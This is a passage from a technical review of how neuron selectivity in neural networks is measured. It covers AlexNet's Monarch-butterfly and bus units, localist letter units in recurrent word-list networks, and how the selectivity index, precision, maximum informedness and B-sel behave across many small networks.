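A lower recall would make the share of wrong images smaller, so it cannot exceed about 98.7 percent, slightly less than Gale and colleagues report. They again report more than 99 percent for the unit with the highest informedness (0.91), which also favours Monarchs. That unit's usual false alarm rate is at most 0.09, which limits the share to about 98.1 percent. These discrepancies hardly weaken their point, because even at 98.7 percent there are 75 wrong images for every Monarch.

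### How the false alarms depend on the data set

A more serious difficulty is that the wrong share depends on how rare butterflies are, and here only one image in 581 shows a Monarch. Suppose that the recall and the usual false alarm rate stay at 0.942 and 0.122, but the data set has ten classes of equal size. For every butterfly there are now nine other images, so

wrong share = (9 × 0.122) / (9 × 0.122 + 0.942) = 0.54

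If the unit responded in the same way, the wrong share would be 11 percent with two equal classes and 99.2 percent with 1,000. The wrong share of 98.7 percent therefore depends on both the unit and this collection of images, and it cannot be compared with a figure from a data set with fewer classes.

The choice of threshold also contributes. Informedness gives equal weight to 1 percent of the butterflies (12 images) and 1 percent of the other images (about 7,200). It therefore favours a low threshold, which lets in many wrong images. Someone using the unit to find butterflies would set the threshold higher.

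The unit scores rather well on AUC, which does not need a threshold. Its AUC for Monarchs must be at least 0.82, because AUC is never smaller than the product of recall and specificity, and that product is never smaller than informedness.

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that whether this makes the unit a butterfly detector is partly a question of terminology. They suggest a moderate standard that more than half of the images in the class should be above some threshold, and most of the images above that threshold should belong to the class. For fc6.1199 to meet this standard, at least 621 butterfly images would have to be above the same threshold, with fewer other images than butterflies above it.

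The measures Gale and colleagues compare do not test the moderate standard directly. Precision over 60 images and recall at perfect precision both use very high thresholds, and so does a version of recall that allows 5 percent of the images above the threshold to be from the wrong class. Maximum informedness uses a much lower one. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. Their evidence is strong if a detector has to be nearly perfect, but weaker if it only has to meet the moderate standard.

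### What the output units score

The unit with the highest recall at perfect precision, fc7.255, is also selective for Monarch butterflies. It has an index of 0.90, a precision of 0.97 and a recall at perfect precision of 0.08, so at least one non-Monarch image activates it more strongly than 92 percent of the Monarch images do.

The last two scores are inconsistent if precision covers the 60 strongest images. A recall of 0.08 means that more than 90 butterflies rank above every non-butterfly image, so the top 60 would all be butterflies and precision would be 1. The scores are consistent if precision covers the top 100, as it did in the 2019 paper.

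A recall of 0.08 is low, but AlexNet's output units do no better, even though training assigns each of these fc8 units to one class. Gale and colleagues (2019) report that their mean recall at perfect precision is only about 0.05. The goldfinch unit, one of the best, scores 0.084, although AlexNet had classified every goldfinch in the test correctly, meaning that each image activated the goldfinch unit more than any other output unit.

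This is possible because the network and the measure make different comparisons. The network classifies an image by comparing the activations of 1,000 output units for that image. Recall at perfect precision compares the activations of one unit across 721,536 images. A blurred goldfinch may activate the goldfinch unit less than a sharp picture of another bird does. The network can still classify both correctly if the other bird activates its own output unit even more.

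AlexNet's final step, softmax, makes each unit's value relative to the other units. It raises e to the power of each fc8 activation and divides the result by the total for all 1,000 units, which turns the activations into probabilities. After this step, the mean recall at perfect precision is about 0.80, and the goldfinch unit's score is 0.952.

The best hidden unit thus scores about as well as a good output unit does before softmax. A low recall at perfect precision means that one cannot read the class from that unit alone without errors. This is only weak evidence that the unit plays no part in recognising the class, since units that plainly do would fail the same test. Gale and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the measure was too strict or too narrow, and a year later they added the signal-detection measures they now recommend.

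### Output classes and visual concepts

The precision scores in this comparison differ somewhat from those in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the measure. For that paper, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, viewed the 60 images that activated a unit most, with the region that drove the response picked out. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. About 60 percent of the units in each layer had a precision above 0.75.

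Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's labels instead of workers and calculated precision as the share of the 60 images that belonged to the most common output class. This can give very different results from the original procedure, because ImageNet has separate classes for different breeds of dog. If a unit's strongest images were 60 dogs of 60 different breeds, its precision would be 1 by the original procedure and 1/60, or about 0.02, by the new one. The difference could plausibly matter in practice, since Zhou and colleagues found 15 dog units among the 256 units of one layer in a network trained on ImageNet.

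Zhou and colleagues can therefore reply that low class precision is no evidence against their detectors, which they defined by concepts that people recognise. They also looked beyond the images that activated each unit most strongly, testing units on 8,220 scenes in which people had outlined the objects. They measured how well the active regions matched the outlines and how precision changed with recall.

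Their reply does not make the top-60 score a valid test of detection, though. The butterfly unit passes even the narrower version of the test, yet it misses 95 percent of the butterflies at the test's threshold. Sixty images are less than 0.01 percent of the image set, so a score based on them leaves out nearly all the cases in which a detector could fail.

Gale and colleagues also used human judges, but for synthetic images. For each unit, a second network generated 100 images designed to activate the unit strongly while still looking realistic. Researchers often use this technique, activation maximisation, to find out what a unit responds to. The study covered all 256 units in conv5, 2,048 in fc6 and 995 in fc8. Each of 333 participants saw about 50 panels, each showing the 100 images for one unit, and decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour,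 shape or texture did not count. Five or six people judged each panel.

The table shows the share of units for which at least 80 percent of the judges saw a common object. For those units, it also shows how often the object matched the class of the strongest real image, and how often it matched the class with the highest selectivity index.

| Layer | Units with a common object | Match with strongest image | Match with selectivity index |
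|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% | 34% | 0% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23% | 19% |
| fc8 (output) | 59.3% | 95% | 95% |

For unit conv5.183, participants named "dogs" and the strongest real image showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". Pictures that look like a recognisable object are evidently a poor guide to the class a hidden unit favours. In conv5, the class with the highest index matches the pictures even less than the class of the single strongest image does.

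Each output unit has a known class, so these units can be used to check the method. It can produce recognisable objects for them, but it often fails. About 41 percent of output units did not reach the 80 percent mark, and every judge of the "toy store" unit said that its images had no common object. Some of the hidden units that failed the test may therefore respond to objects too.

People find many more interpretable units when they look at real images than at synthetic ones. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), raters confirmed a description for 194 of the 256 conv5 units in a version of AlexNet. Some descriptions named colours, textures, materials or parts of objects, most of which Gale and colleagues would have excluded. Even without all of these, 135 units (53 percent) remain, compared with 4.3 percent for the synthetic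 images.

The tasks also differed in ways that probably matter. The raters looked at highlighted patches of photographs and judged a description someone else had written, whereas Gale and colleagues' participants had to find the common object themselves in artificial pictures. The share of "interpretable" units in a layer depends on the pictures and the question as well as the layer.

### The bus units

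AlexNet was already old by 2020, so Gale and colleagues also looked at GoogLeNet and VGG-16, two later image classifiers. They took the units with the highest published IoU for "bus", rather than running network dissection themselves, and examined how these units responded to ImageNet images. ImageNet's three bus classes are school bus, trolleybus and minibus. Two of the networks had been trained on Places-365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and forests.

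| Network and training data | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Class selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, Places-365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

On average, images of buses activate these units between 3 and 10 times as strongly as other images do, but none of the units reaches the 0.75 cut-off for precision. The first unit has the highest IoU for buses of any unit in its network, yet none of the images that activate it most strongly has a bus label.

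Labels may account for part of the disagreement. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, so the unit's response to a street scene containing a bus counts as an error if the picture is labelled "traffic light". Network dissection uses labels for individual pixels and would count the response to that bus as correct. Checking the images that activate the unit most strongly would show how often this happens. Alternatively, the unit may respond to something that buses share with other objects, such as rows of windows, and an IoU cut-off of 0.04 would not exclude such a unit.

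Zhou, Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off on different grounds, reporting that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. The bus units do not contradict this, because the claim is about comparisons between networks. But a stable order does not show that the units above the cut-off detect anything, since the order could be stable even if every one of those units responded mostly to other things.

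## Letter units in recurrent networks: a cut-off that moved

Localist units, which Gale and colleagues could not find in AlexNet, first appeared in much smaller networks trained to recall lists of words. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argued that these networks learn localist units because they have to hold several words at once. Their evidence was the number of units above a cut-off, and later papers changed the cut-off. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, retested the claim and got a different result.

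### The superposition catastrophe

A recurrent network feeds the activations of its hidden layer back into that layer at the next step, so traces of earlier inputs remain while new ones arrive. By the end of a list of words, one hidden layer has to represent them all, and the combined pattern can be ambiguous. Suppose that four hidden units code for four words, with two active units per word. "Cat" activates units 1 and 2, "dog" 3 and 4, "pen" 1 and 3, and "cup" 2 and 4. Cat and dog together activate all four units, but so do pen and cup, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe, and it does not arise if each word has its own unit.

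The 2014 network had 200 hidden units with activations between 0 and 1. It received lists of one, three, five or seven words and then had to activate the output unit for every word in the list, in any order. Each word had three letters from an invented alphabet of 30, which included vowel sounds such as "ea". The vocabulary had either 30 or 300 words.

With the small vocabulary of 30 words, Bowers and colleagues found units that each responded to a single word. These word units were more common when the lists were longer and when the input codes for different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit. With 300 words, which outnumbered the hidden units, the word units disappeared and letter units appeared instead, but only in networks trained on lists. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, while those trained on lists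 of three had an average of six and those trained on lists of five or seven had an average of 28.

Martin points out two weaknesses. The network's accuracy on seven-word lists from the large vocabulary was only about 20 percent, so many of the selective units came from a network that mostly failed at its task. The researchers also tested the units on single words, but a unit that responds to "n" in the first word of a list might respond to another letter later on, in which case it would not be a detector for "n".

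### The gap between a class and everything else

Martin calls the score in these papers B-sel. It is the gap between the weakest response to the favoured class and the strongest response to anything else:

B-sel = min(a_A) − max(a_rest)

If words containing "k" activate a unit between 0.9 and 1, and all other words activate it between 0 and 0.2, its B-sel is 0.7, the gap between 0.2 and 0.9. An "OFF" unit responds less to every member of its class than to anything else, and its gap has a minus sign in the original papers. If the two sets of responses overlap, the score is 0. The invented unit in the first section, which was silent for 90 of the 100 images in class A, would score 0 for that class. The unit that gave exactly 1 for class A and 0.1 for everything else would score 0.9.

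Any ON unit with a positive B-sel meets the definition of a localist unit that Gale and colleagues applied to AlexNet. A cut-off of 0.5 also requires the gap to cover half of the unit's possible range. How much this adds depends on the class. For a letter that occurs in 30 words, a positive score is hard to reach because all 30 must activate the unit more than any other word does. When each class is a single word, every unit has a positive score for the word that activates it most, barring ties, so only the cut-off separates selective units from the rest.

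### From 0.5 to 0.1 and back

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015, cited in later papers as 2016) trained a similar network to recall words in the right order. They found 33 selective units above a cut-off of 0.1, covering 23 of the 30 letters, and 14 at a cut-off of 0.5, each for a different letter. The paper concludes that the network learned localist codes for most letters, which is true at 0.1 but not at 0.5. Five further runs averaged 23.8 selective units at 0.1 and 12.4 at 0.5.

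The choice of cut-off did not affect the main comparison, because networks trained on single words, or on lists from a small vocabulary, had no units above even the lower cut-off. It matters more in a later test. Bowers and colleagues rebuilt earlier networks to see whether those that could recall new items had more selective units. One network that succeeded had 34 units above 0.1 and 18 above 0.5. For the networks that failed, they report only that no units exceeded 0.5, so readers cannot tell how many units in those networks scored between the two cut-offs.

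In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) returned to 0.5 as their main cut-off. They also looked for units above 0.4 and 0.3, and used 0.1 only to check that untrained networks had no localist units.

| Work | What the network learned | Cut-off for B-sel |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues (2014) | lists of words, any order | 0.5 |
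| Bowers and colleagues (2015) | lists of words, in order | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Vankov and Bowers | arbitrary pairs of inputs and outputs | 0.5, rechecked at 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Gale and colleagues | photographs of objects | 0, by their definition of localist |
| Martin | lists of words, any order | 0.1 for words, 0 for letters |

The 2015 paper on word lists gives the score of every unit above 0.1, so readers can recount its units at a higher cut-off. Zhou and colleagues changed the measure, from precision (above 0.75) to intersection over union (above 0.04), so readers can't convert a count of detectors made with the first measure into a count made with the second.

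### Silencing the 33 letter units

If the network uses a letter unit to recall its letter, silencing the unit should cause failures on words with that letter and on no others. Bowers and colleagues silenced each of the 33 units in turn and tested the network on all 1,000 possible words, one at a time, with each letter occurring in 100 words. For the four OFF units, they predicted that the network would instead fail on every word without the letter.

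Three of the 33 units behaved almost exactly as predicted. Silencing unit 152, which scored 0.42 for "i", made the network fail on every word containing "i". The other two were OFF units. Silencing the one that scored −0.45 for "o" made the network fail on every word without "o", and silencing the one that scored −0.17 for "v" made it fail on 97 percent of words without "v". All three would have fallen short of a cut-off of 0.5. Only unit 152 is a convincing localist unit, since the researchers advise against using the term for OFF units, which seem to help represent every letter except one.

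Unit 155 had the highest score in the network, 0.99, also for "i". Silencing it caused no failures on words with "i", and the network still recalled 99 percent of the others. Unit 152 may have made up for the loss, as Bowers and colleagues suggest, but unit 155 did not do the same when they silenced unit 152. The network then could not recall a single word with "i", even though unit 155 was intact and had a much higher score. Silencing the units for "j", "n", "x" and "z" had no effect either, although none of those letters had a second selective unit as a backup.

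Silencing one of the 29 ON units caused failures on an average of 25 percent of the words with its letter, compared with about 1 percent of other words. But units with higher scores did not cause more failures. Based on the published scores, the average was 16 percent for the 14 units at or above the stricter cut-off of 0.5 and 33 percent for the 15 units below it. The correlation between score and failure rate is about −0.23, which could easily be chance with 29 units.

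Bowers and colleagues argue that under any plausible theory of localist coding, no single neuron is indispensable, because the brain would keep several copies of it. By that standard, a 25 percent loss from silencing one of 200 units is large. The test also used single words, which do not raise the superposition problem, so it may have missed damage that would appear with lists of words.

### What a count of zero leaves open

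The need to hold several items at once is only one possible reason for a network to learn localist units. Vankov and Bowers tested another, the need to link inputs to arbitrary outputs, as when two similar faces have unrelated names. Their networks were not recurrent and learned one item at a time.

In one simulation, 500 artificial patterns formed 50 categories of ten, and the network had to give the same output for every pattern in a category. Vankov and Bowers used two levels of similarity within categories and two between them, with ten runs per combination. None of the 40 networks had a unit above 0.3. In another simulation, each pattern had a separate output, and again no unit was above 0.3 in any of the 36 conditions, with ten runs each.

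Localist units did appear in the paper's last simulation, which used 400 photographs of 40 people. Networks that learned one output per person had an average of six person-specific units, while those that learned a separate output for each photograph had none. Vankov and Bowers say they have no good explanation for why localist units appeared with the photographs and not with the artificial categories.

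The zeros are good evidence that the artificial tasks do not produce units with wide gaps, but they are not evidence that the similarity of the patterns leaves selectivity unchanged, because the count would be zero in both conditions even if the best unit scored 0.05 in one and 0.25 in the other. The score itself also discards information, even without a cut-off. Suppose nine of the ten patterns in a category activate a unit at 0.9, the tenth at 0.2, and all other patterns at 0.3. This unit and one that responds at random both have a B-sel of 0, although the first has an AUC of 0.90 and the second about 0.50.

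A continuous measure can show differences in selectivity even when no units pass the cut-off. When Martin made the labels of handwritten digits more arbitrary by shuffling eight of the ten classes, the mean maximum informedness of the hidden units fell from 0.50 to 0.29, though the networks also learned the shuffled labels less well. This goes against the original prediction that arbitrary labels would increase selectivity.

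### The retest

Martin trained networks on the 2014 task with both vocabularies and all four list lengths, using the input code that had produced the most selective units. He tested them on whole lists instead of single words and recorded every unit at every position in the list. Two experiments used simple recurrent units like the original ones, and a third used LSTMs, recurrent units with learned gates that control what they keep and forget. Each experiment had 40 networks.

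No unit in any trained network scored above 0.5, and the highest scores were 0.47 for a word and 0.41 for a letter. Martin therefore lowered the cut-off to 0.1 for words and 0 for letters, which gave the predicted effect a better chance to appear. He still found no significant effect of list length on the number of selective units in any experiment. With 300 words, his networks had about one letter unit at most, compared with up to 28 in the 2014 networks.

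Only about a third of the selective units kept the same preference at every position in the list. This supports his objection to calling a unit a letter detector after testing it on single words, although his units were much less selective than the original ones.

His last experiment measured untrained networks. The table compares them with trained networks that started from the same large random weights as in 2014. It gives the average number of word-selective units per network, out of 200, at each position in the list.

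| Words in list | 30 words, trained | 30 words, untrained | 300 words, trained | 300 words, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 35.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 41.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 44.9 | 40.4 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

Most of the selective units in the small-vocabulary networks evidently arise without training. The highest score across all four experiments, 0.498, came from an untrained network. When Martin started from smaller random weights, both trained and untrained networks had far fewer word-selective units, so the starting weights affected the count more than training did.

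Letter units also appeared by chance, and more often than Martin expected. With 30 words, each letter occurs in three of them. The probability that those three are the most active, or the least active, is

2 × (3/30) × (2/29) × (1/28) = 0.00049

From this he expected one letter unit in every 2,000, but that calculation is for one particular letter, and a unit counts if it is selective for any of the 30. The probability that a unit counts is therefore about 0.015, which gives three expected units in a network of 200. The untrained networks had between 22 and 29. The extra units probably arise because words that share a letter also share input units, so even random weights give them similar activations.

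Chance cannot explain the original result, though. A letter unit in the large vocabulary has to separate 30 words from 270 others, and the untrained networks had almost no such units. Martin accepts that the 2014 networks must have learned their letter units.

Bowers and colleagues could fairly object that this was not a replication. Martin used different software and a different method of adjusting the weights, and he set the hidden activations to 0 at the start of each list instead of the original program's 0.5. He tried the original settings, but the networks did not learn the task. Vankov, who ran the 2014 simulations, told him that the results might depend on the starting weights and the training method, neither of which the paper had discussed.

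They could also point to the last row of the table, where the number of word-selective units with 300 words rises to 8.0 for seven-word lists in the trained networks but not in the untrained ones. Martin appears to have tested the effect of list length on both vocabularies together, and the large difference between the vocabularies could have hidden a smaller effect of list length. Still, the rise is in word units, whereas the 2014 networks had letter units in that condition. The rise is also based on only five networks per list length.

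The strongest form of the hypothesis fails despite these objections. In 2017, Vankov and Bowers wrote that they had argued localist codes "are required" to overcome superposition. But Martin's simple recurrent networks, with almost no letter units, recalled 29 and 36 percent of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, at least matching the original accuracy of about 20 percent. His LSTMs recalled 98 percent with no letter units. A network can therefore hold several words at once without localist units, at least when their order does not matter. Martin did not test whether it can also recall new words in order, as the 2015 network did.

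The weaker claim that longer lists make units more selective under the original training conditions could still be true. Testing it would require rerunning the original program, changing one setting at a time, and reporting the scores of all 200 units instead of how many scored above 0.5.

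## The same measures across many models

The cut-off of 0.5 identified letter units in the 2014 recurrent networks but none in Martin's. Selectivity scores are higher in some networks, layers and data sets than in others, so the same cut-off can include nearly every unit in one network and none in another. In an earlier chapter of his thesis, Martin applied four measures to 78 small networks. The results show how much the level of selectivity depends on the network, the data and the measure.

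### Seventy-eight small networks

Each network was trained on one of three data sets. Iris contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. MNIST contains images of the ten handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST ("fashion" below) contains images of ten kinds of clothing. The networks had either one hidden layer of sigmoid units (whose activations lie between 0 and 1), one hidden layer of ReLU units, or four layers of ReLU units. Each had 20, 40, 200 or 400 hidden units in total.

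Three runs per combination produced 108 networks. Martin discarded 30 that failed to learn the task, along with all "dead" ReLU units, which give zero for every input, leaving 9,547 units. He scored them on the items their network had classified correctly, using the class selectivity index, maximum informedness, B-sel and a version of precision. Precision over 60 items could not exceed 0.83 on iris, which has only 50 flowers per species, so he calculated it over as many items as the class contains, or over all the active items if there were fewer.

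| Condition | Networks | Index | Precision | Maximum informedness | B-sel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 36 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 28 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Fashion | 14 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| One sigmoid layer | 32 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| One ReLU layer | 19 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Four ReLU layers | 27 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 20 hidden units | 14 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
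| 40 hidden units | 17 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 200 hidden units | 24 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 400 hidden units | 23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Layer 1 of 4 | 27 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Layer 2 of 4 | 27 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Layer 3 of 4 | 27 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Layer 4 of 4 | 27 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

The first ten rows appear to weight each network equally, whereas the layer rows weight each unit equally. This would explain why maximum informedness is 0.80 for the four-layer networks but at most 0.74 in any of their layers.

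Iris produces the most selective units according to three of the four measures, while MNIST does according to the index. Fashion ranks last or joint last on all four, though its B-sel scores do not differ significantly from MNIST's (p = 1.0). As the networks grow, maximum informedness falls from 0.90 to 0.72, but the index and precision do not change significantly.

These networks were tiny even by 2021 standards, so their average selectivity does not indicate how selective neurons are in a large modern model. The faults they expose in the measures are more general, because those faults follow from the formulas.

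### What the failed networks did to the averages

All 36 iris networks learned their task, compared with 28 of the MNIST networks and 14 of the fashion networks. The failures were spread unevenly across the other conditions, so the proportion of each data set differs between rows of the table. Iris networks make up 12 of the 19 successful networks with one ReLU layer but only 12 of the 32 with a sigmoid layer.

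Martin concludes that ReLU units are more selective than sigmoid units because all four measures are highest for one ReLU layer. For maximum informedness, the mixture of data sets is enough to explain this difference. If the type of network made no difference, the mixture would give averages of about 0.77 for one sigmoid layer, 0.85 for one ReLU layer and 0.79 for four. The measured averages are 0.77, 0.82 and 0.80.

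The mixture of data sets cannot explain the differences in the index, because iris and the other two data sets have nearly the same average index. It also explains only a small part of the difference in precision. ReLU units output zero for many inputs, and both measures tend to rise when a unit outputs zero for most of the data. The evidence that ReLU raises selectivity therefore comes mainly from two measures that these zeros tend to inflate.

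The apparent effect of size also partly reflects which networks failed. Iris accounts for 64 percent of the networks with 20 units but 39 percent of those with 400. This difference alone would lower maximum informedness by about 0.08. The measured drop is 0.18, so size may still have a smaller effect.

### One set of units, three counts

Martin also counted the same units by three criteria: the precision cut-off of 0.75 from Zhou and colleagues, a maximum informedness of 1, and the B-sel cut-off of 0.5 from the 2014 word-list networks. A maximum informedness of 1 means some threshold perfectly separates one class from everything else, as in a localist unit.

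| Data set | Units | Precision above 0.75 | Maximum informedness of 1 | B-sel above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4,194 | 4,048 (97%) | 2,800 (67%) | 99 (2%) |
| MNIST | 3,529 | 1,403 (40%) | 6 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Fashion | 1,824 | 590 (32%) | 6 (0.3%) | 0 |

The share of iris units that count as selective is 97, 67 or 2 percent, depending on the criterion. The criterion also affects the comparison between data sets. The iris share is 2.4 times the MNIST share by precision and almost 400 times by maximum informedness.

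A cut-off is also easier to reach on some data than on others. If a unit responds equally to all classes, about a third of the items that activate it most will belong to any one class on iris, compared with a tenth on MNIST. The precision cut-off of 0.75 is therefore much closer to chance on iris. One iris species also has much shorter petals than the other two, so a unit that mostly tracks petal length can separate that species perfectly.

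None of the score distributions has a natural break at these cut-offs. Precision and maximum informedness each have two peaks when all the networks are pooled, but these may not reflect the two distinct types that, according to MacCallum and colleagues, would justify a split. Two peaks can also result from pooling an easy data set with two harder ones, or from a measure that gives many different units the same top score.

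### Floors and ceilings

A measure has a ceiling effect when many units that differ in selectivity all get its highest score, and a floor effect when many get its lowest. All four measures have one or the other. Four of the units that Martin plotted show where these effects occur.

| What the unit does | Index | Precision | Maximum informedness | B-sel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates one iris species by a wide gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
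| Barely separates one digit from the others | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | below 0.01 |
| Responds to a single image of a digit | 1.0 | 1.0 | below 0.01 | 0 |
| Responds to several kinds of clothing | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0 |

The index and precision give a unit that responds to only one image the same score as a unit that responds to every image in its class. Units that rarely respond are common in these networks. Twenty percent of the units gave zero for more than 90 percent of the images, and 11 percent gave zero for 99 percent. Maximum informedness avoids this error because it depends on the share of the class that a unit responds to, and one image is only about a thousandth of its class.

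Maximum informedness has its own ceiling, at perfect separation. Two-thirds of the iris units reach it, so the measure cannot distinguish units with wide gaps from those with narrow ones. B-sel can, but it is 0 for all but 12 of the 5,353 MNIST and fashion units. A study using only B-sel would find no difference between those two data sets, even though their averages on maximum informedness are 0.68 and 0.59.

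For the clothing unit in the last row, the measures even give different favoured classes. The index gives the class with the highest mean, precision gives the class with the most items near the top, and maximum informedness gives a third class, whose items are all at least slightly active.

Martin considers maximum informedness the most reliable of the four. He also suggests adding B-sel to it, which would give a scale from 0 to 2. The first two units in the table would then score 1.93 and about 1.00 instead of tying. The sum would still describe each unit by a single class, and on MNIST and fashion hardly any units would score above 1.

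### How the index moves when detection does not

The number of classes affects the index on small data sets as well as on ImageNet. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to nothing else scores 0.80 with ten classes but 0.33 with three. This may be why the index is the only measure that ranks MNIST, with ten classes, above iris, with three.

Maximum informedness depends on the number of classes. For the same unit, it rises from 0.50 with three classes to 0.89 with ten and 0.999 with 1,000, because the second class makes up a smaller share of the images outside the first. Half of the active images belong to the first class in every case.

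The index also depends on how often a unit is silent. Take a ReLU unit in a network with ten equally large classes, and suppose that its activation is 1.2 for every image of class A and 1.0 for every other image:

index = (1.2 − 1.0) / (1.2 + 1.0) = 0.09

Now lower the unit's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted sum, by 1.0. The activations become 0.2 and 0:

index = (0.2 − 0) / (0.2 + 0) = 1

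The index has risen from near the bottom of its scale to the top, and the share of images that leave the unit silent from 0 to 90 percent. But a threshold separates class A perfectly in both cases, so maximum informedness and AUC stay at 1. If adjusting the next layer's biases makes up for the missing 1.0, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before.

Dead units, which are silent for every image, can also change a layer's average. Morcos and colleagues give a dead channel an index of 0, whereas Martin leaves dead units out. His 36 iris networks had 5,940 hidden units, and he excluded 29 percent of them as dead, leaving 4,194. Counting the dead units as 0 would lower the average index across all the iris units by 29 percent.

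### Units that switch off for a class

The scores so far don't capture OFF units, which respond less to a class than to everything else. One fashion unit outputs 0 for every item in one class and 1 for every item in the other nine. It seems almost unselective on the ordinary measures, with an index of 0.07 and a maximum informedness of 0.13. When Martin scored it for switching off, it got 1.0 on all four measures. He reports no other unit in the thesis that did so.

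He then rescored all 9,547 units in both directions and kept the higher score for each.

| Measure | Share that score highest by switching off | Average, switching on only | Average, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-sel | 11% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Precision | 33% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Maximum informedness | 35% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Class selectivity index | 80% | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The 80 percent for the index is mostly an artefact. Any class with a mean activation of 0 gets an index of −1, which counts as 1 once the sign is dropped. If a unit is active for only one digit, the other nine tie with that digit, and Martin's program chose the first on the list. He recommends using the index only for units that switch on. For the other three measures, including units that switch off hardly affects the average, but it can completely change an individual unit's score.

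### Labels that follow from the inputs

In Vankov and Bowers's experiment with artificial categories, no unit passed the B-sel cut-off. Martin suspected that this floor effect had hidden an effect of similarity, so he ran a similar experiment with maximum informedness.

His data sets contained 500 patterns in ten classes. He measured the similarity of two patterns by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have no active element in common. In the most systematic data set, the similarity was about 0.85 within classes and 0.5 between them. In the three least systematic data sets, it was the same within and between classes, so similarity to other patterns did not indicate a pattern's class. He trained 1,080 networks, all of which learned every pattern.

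The average maximum informedness was 0.81 for the most systematic data set, 0.73 and 0.74 for two intermediate ones, and between 0.58 and 0.65 for the three least systematic. The measure may not be the only reason Martin found an effect, since Vankov and Bowers used 50 small categories, each with a random pattern of outputs, whereas Martin used ten classes of 50 patterns and gave each class its own output unit.

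In a second experiment, he varied the similarity from class to class within the same data set. Units that favoured a class were more selective the more the similarity within that class exceeded its similarity to other classes, with a correlation of 0.99 across the ten class averages. One network had only nine live units, and four of the ten classes had no unit that favoured them. It still classified every pattern correctly, so a network can recognise a class without having a unit selective for it.

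In the experiment with shuffled digit labels, selectivity fell as more classes were shuffled. Average maximum informedness was 0.50 with correct labels, 0.45 with two shuffled classes, 0.42 with five and 0.29 with eight. Accuracy with eight was only 60 percent, which makes the cause of the lower selectivity harder to isolate. The networks with 500 hidden units still learned all of these labels, so their scores alone would be a cleaner test, but the published averages combine three sizes of network.

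Average selectivity rose and then fell as Martin made the labels easier to predict. He marked digits with four bright pixels, in a different place for each class, so that the pixels alone identified the class. The average rose from 0.52 with no marked classes to 0.57 with two and 0.60 with five, then fell to 0.57 with eight and 0.55 with all ten. All the networks reached full accuracy, and they trained faster as more classes were marked. The peak at five, for which he has no explanation, is evidence against the simple rule that easier tasks produce more selective units.

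Average maximum informedness on unmodified MNIST is 0.68 in the 78-network comparison, but 0.50 and 0.52 in the last two experiments. The networks differed in type and size, and the averages may weight large networks differently. The gap between experiments is about twice the 0.09 difference between MNIST and fashion, so even a score for the same data set and measure does not carry over to other networks.

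### Depth, regularisation and training

The rise in selectivity with depth is the most consistent of these effects. All four measures rise from the first to the last layer of Martin's four-layer networks. Morcos and colleagues found that the index also rises with depth in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers who apply the same class selectivity cut-off to every layer will therefore usually count more selective units in a late layer than in an early one, so a difference between two networks may only reflect which layers were sampled.

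Batch normalisation rescales a unit's activations using their mean and spread over a batch of training images. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, it substantially lowered the class selectivity index but raised the mutual information between a unit's activation and the class. These results are compatible because a unit can have a lower index and still carry more information about the class. With ten equally large classes, a unit that responds to only one class has an index of 1 and carries 0.47 bits, while a unit that responds equally to five has an index of 0.38 and carries 1 bit. Whether batch normalisation makes units "less selective" therefore depends on whether the term means favouring one class or distinguishing among classes.

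Dropout, which silences a random share of units at each training step, does not affect selectivity consistently either. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) varied that share. According to Martin's summary, silencing 20 percent of units produced slightly fewer highly selective units than silencing none or half, while silencing 70 or 90 percent produced far more.

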